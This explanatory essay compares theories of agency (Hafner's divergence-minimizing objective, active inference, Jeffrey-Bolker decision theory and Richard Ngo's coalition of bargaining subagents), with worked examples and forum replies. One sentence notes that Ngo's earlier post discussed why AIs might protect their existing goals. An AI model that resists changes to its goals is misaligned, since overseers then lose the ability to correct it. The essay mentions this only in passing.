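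The objective also differs from that of active inference. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) writes the divergence as G plus the information gain, minus the entropy of the predicted observations, which again equals G minus the ambiguity. As a result, Hafner and colleagues explain, an active inference agent with nothing left to learn seeks the most probable input under its target, whereas their agent tries to receive each input as often as the target specifies.

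For example, an agent gives one image a preference probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. It can watch a screen that always shows its favourite, or one that picks an image at random with those same probabilities. The agent knows how both screens work, so neither has any epistemic value.

| | Always the favourite | Random, 80% favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −0.223 | −0.500 |
| G | 0.223 | 0.500 |
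| Divergence from the target | 0.223 | 0 |

An expected utility maximizer and an active inference agent both choose the favourite, while the divergence minimizer chooses the random screen. This prediction is new, but it contradicts both theories. The students who preferred varied snack lotteries give it some support, because the model that Schwartenbeck and colleagues fitted to their choices minimized risk alone.

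Hafner and colleagues argue that a target distribution is more general than a utility function, because every system has a distribution but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. They present no experiments. They acknowledge that their objective can describe any settled system trivially, by using its actual behaviour as the target, though utility functions allow trivial fits as well.

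Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, relates active inference and empowerment to a theory in which agents have no explicit rewards or preferences and seek only to make their future actions and states as varied as possible. They avoid death because it would end that variety. Kiefer argues that such agents still depend on an implicit "survival instinct", and that a separate preference distribution isn't fundamental to active inference. However, an agent with no other preferences has no reason to choose warmth over cold if both leave its future equally varied, so this approach leaves out most of the preferences that expected utility theory was meant to represent.

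### Two measures over the same events

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a version of expected utility theory in the 1960s that treats actions, weather and outcomes as events of the same kind. Abram Demski explains it geometrically in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*. Each event A has a probability P(A) and a second quantity, Q(A), which is its probability multiplied by its expected utility. If two events can't both happen, the P of "one or the other" is the sum of their P's, and the same is true of Q. Expected utility is the ratio of the two measures:

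V(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

The main condition on preferences is averaging, which Bolker (1998) describes in *The Logic of Decision*. If the agent prefers B to A, and A and B can't both happen, then "A or B" must rank between them.

Different pairs of measures can represent the same preferences. Suppose the walker is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it. We can form a second description by adding a tenth of Q to P for every event, then dividing both measures by 1.45 so that the probabilities add up to one:

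| Event | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 0.3 | 5 | 0.310 | 3.33 |
| Umbrella, dry | 0.2 | 5 | 0.207 | 3.33 |
| No umbrella, rain | 0.3 | 0 | 0.207 | 0 |
| No umbrella, dry | 0.2 | 10 | 0.276 | 5 |

Taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5, and leaving it had 4. These are now 3.33 and 2.86. All other events keep their order too, so we can't tell from the walker's preferences which description is right. In the new one, the walker cares less about having free hands in dry weather but thinks the chance of rain after leaving the umbrella at home is 43% instead of 60%.

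The same strange effect occurs in Demski's own example, where the traveller's choice of path becomes evidence about which world they are in. One could forbid this by requiring the weather to be independent of the traveller's action. Savage's framework rules out such redescriptions, which Demski considers cheating. According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, the probabilities also become unique if utilities are unbounded, or if the agent directly judges which of two events is more likely.

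Philosophers often associate the framework with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it indicates about the world. Joyce (1999) proved a similar theorem for causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it would cause. The choice between the two theories therefore doesn't settle whether to use this kind of framework.

Commenters on AI safety forums see Jeffrey and Bolker's theory as an alternative to active inference for uniting beliefs and goals. It represents both as measures over the same events, whereas active inference represents both as probability distributions. The theory also lets an agent compare events without first assigning a utility to every complete description of the world. Some commenters doubt that it is more than a mathematical trick. One defender compares it to finance, where traders price assets using probabilities adjusted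 for investors' attitudes to risk.

Demski also suggests that agents with different beliefs could merge by averaging their measures, but says he hasn't worked out the details. Averaging can produce an agent that prefers the option both original agents like less. Suppose Alice gives option A a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 10, and option B a probability of 0.9 and a utility of 9. Bob gives A a probability of 0.9 and a utility of 2, and B a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 1. Both prefer A, but averaging their measures gives A a utility of 2.8 and B a utility of 8.2, so the merged agent prefers B. This can't happen if Alice and Bob agree on how likely each option is.

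The theory includes active inference only in a limited sense. Averaging rules out preferring a fair lottery between A and B to both prizes. As in expected utility theory, a modeller can get around this by giving utility to events about the agent's own beliefs, and this leads to the same predictions.

### A coalition of subagents

Richard Ngo starts from conflict inside an agent and suggests treating the agent as a coalition of subagents that bargain with one another. His earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, discussed why AIs might protect their existing goals instead of letting them converge on a single simple one.

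Ngo argues that expected utility theory separates beliefs from goals, although agents describe both using the same concepts. If an apple-picking robot discovers that "apple" covers two different fruits, it has to revise both its forecasts and its goal. Active inference can put beliefs and goals into one model, but it ignores conflict among goals, including the possibility that one part of an agent gains by misleading another.

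He would therefore add prediction markets, auctions and votes to active inference, to give subagents better incentives. The market prices would be the coalition's beliefs, and the result of the vote would be its goals. One voting method he considers is to draw a ballot at random. If 60% of the subagents vote for apples and 40% for pears, the draw has a 0.6 chance of picking apples and a 0.4 chance of picking pears, and these probabilities can serve as the preference distribution. The coalition can then score a plan by how far its outcomes diverge from that distribution. A plan that guarantees apples scores 0.511, one that guarantees pears scores 0.916, and a 60–40 lottery between them scores 0.

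This justifies the preference for lotteries better than ordinary active inference does, since a lottery gives both groups a chance. The coalition violates the independence axiom, but Ngo cites Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the axiom because he thinks a rational agent should be able to commit to fairness. One problem is that the apple voters will want another draw if the first one favours pears.

Random ballots also encourage compromise. Suppose two subagents each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a mixed crate at 0.8. Voting for their favourites gives each an expected 0.5, so both gain if they both vote for the mixed crate. Ngo expects repeated deals like this to build coalitions within coalitions. He also warns that subagents could adopt extreme positions to win larger concessions.

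### Would the subagents merge?

Ngo illustrates the limits of expected utility with Alice and Bob, who both want as much cake as possible and value each additional cake as much as the last. If they merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whoever's utility has more weight. If the weights are the same, it rates every way of dividing the cake as equally good.

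One commenter replied that Alice and Bob should welcome the equal-weight agent, because it would give the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. Suppose a weekly budget buys 12 cakes for one of them or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be cheaper to supply. Each would get an average of 6 cakes a week if the whole budget went to whoever is cheaper, compared with 5.5 if it were split evenly.

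Another commenter generalized the argument. Ideal bargainers would never accept a deal if another deal was better for both. If they can also toss coins to choose between deals, the possible pairs of utilities form a convex figure, and every deal on its outer edge maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities. The complete class theorem uses the same geometry, with dry weather and rain in place of Alice and Bob. So ideal bargainers would merge into an expected utility maximizer, perhaps after tossing a coin to choose which one.

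Ngo accepts much of this for ideal bargaining but thinks it breaks down easily. Alice and Bob would have reasons to misreport their costs, and whoever lost the coin toss would have a reason to break the deal. Once they had merged into one utility function, nothing would protect their separate interests. His reply is persuasive for people and companies, which can lie and break agreements, but weaker for subagents that can inspect each other and make binding commitments.

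A third commenter considered the coalition unnecessary, since a single agent could choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse. *Hierarchical Agency* further requires that in such theories the whole be the same type of thing as its parts. A theory fails if its agents vote and the result is only a contract. Ngo's coalition could meet this standard if its prices and votes worked as beliefs and goals, but he acknowledges that bargaining might produce a decision procedure with no beliefs or goals. He calls the work "vague and tentative".

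The proposal could still lead to a distinctive prediction. Ngo cites work by Andrew Critch on agents that share control of a decision but disagree about the future. In effect, they bet their influence on their forecasts. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal influence, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.4. If it rains, Alice's share rises to two thirds, and the coalition's goals move towards hers, even on matters unrelated to the weather.

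In a standard expected utility model, rain would change the agent's beliefs but not its utilities. In standard active inference, the preference distribution would also stay the same. An expected utility theorist could reproduce the shift by making the utility of cake depend on whether it had rained, but would have no reason to do so in advance. Researchers could look for the effect in committees, whose members can state their forecasts and wishes beforehand. To test it in a person or a language model, they would first have to identify the subagents without using the choices they wanted to predict.
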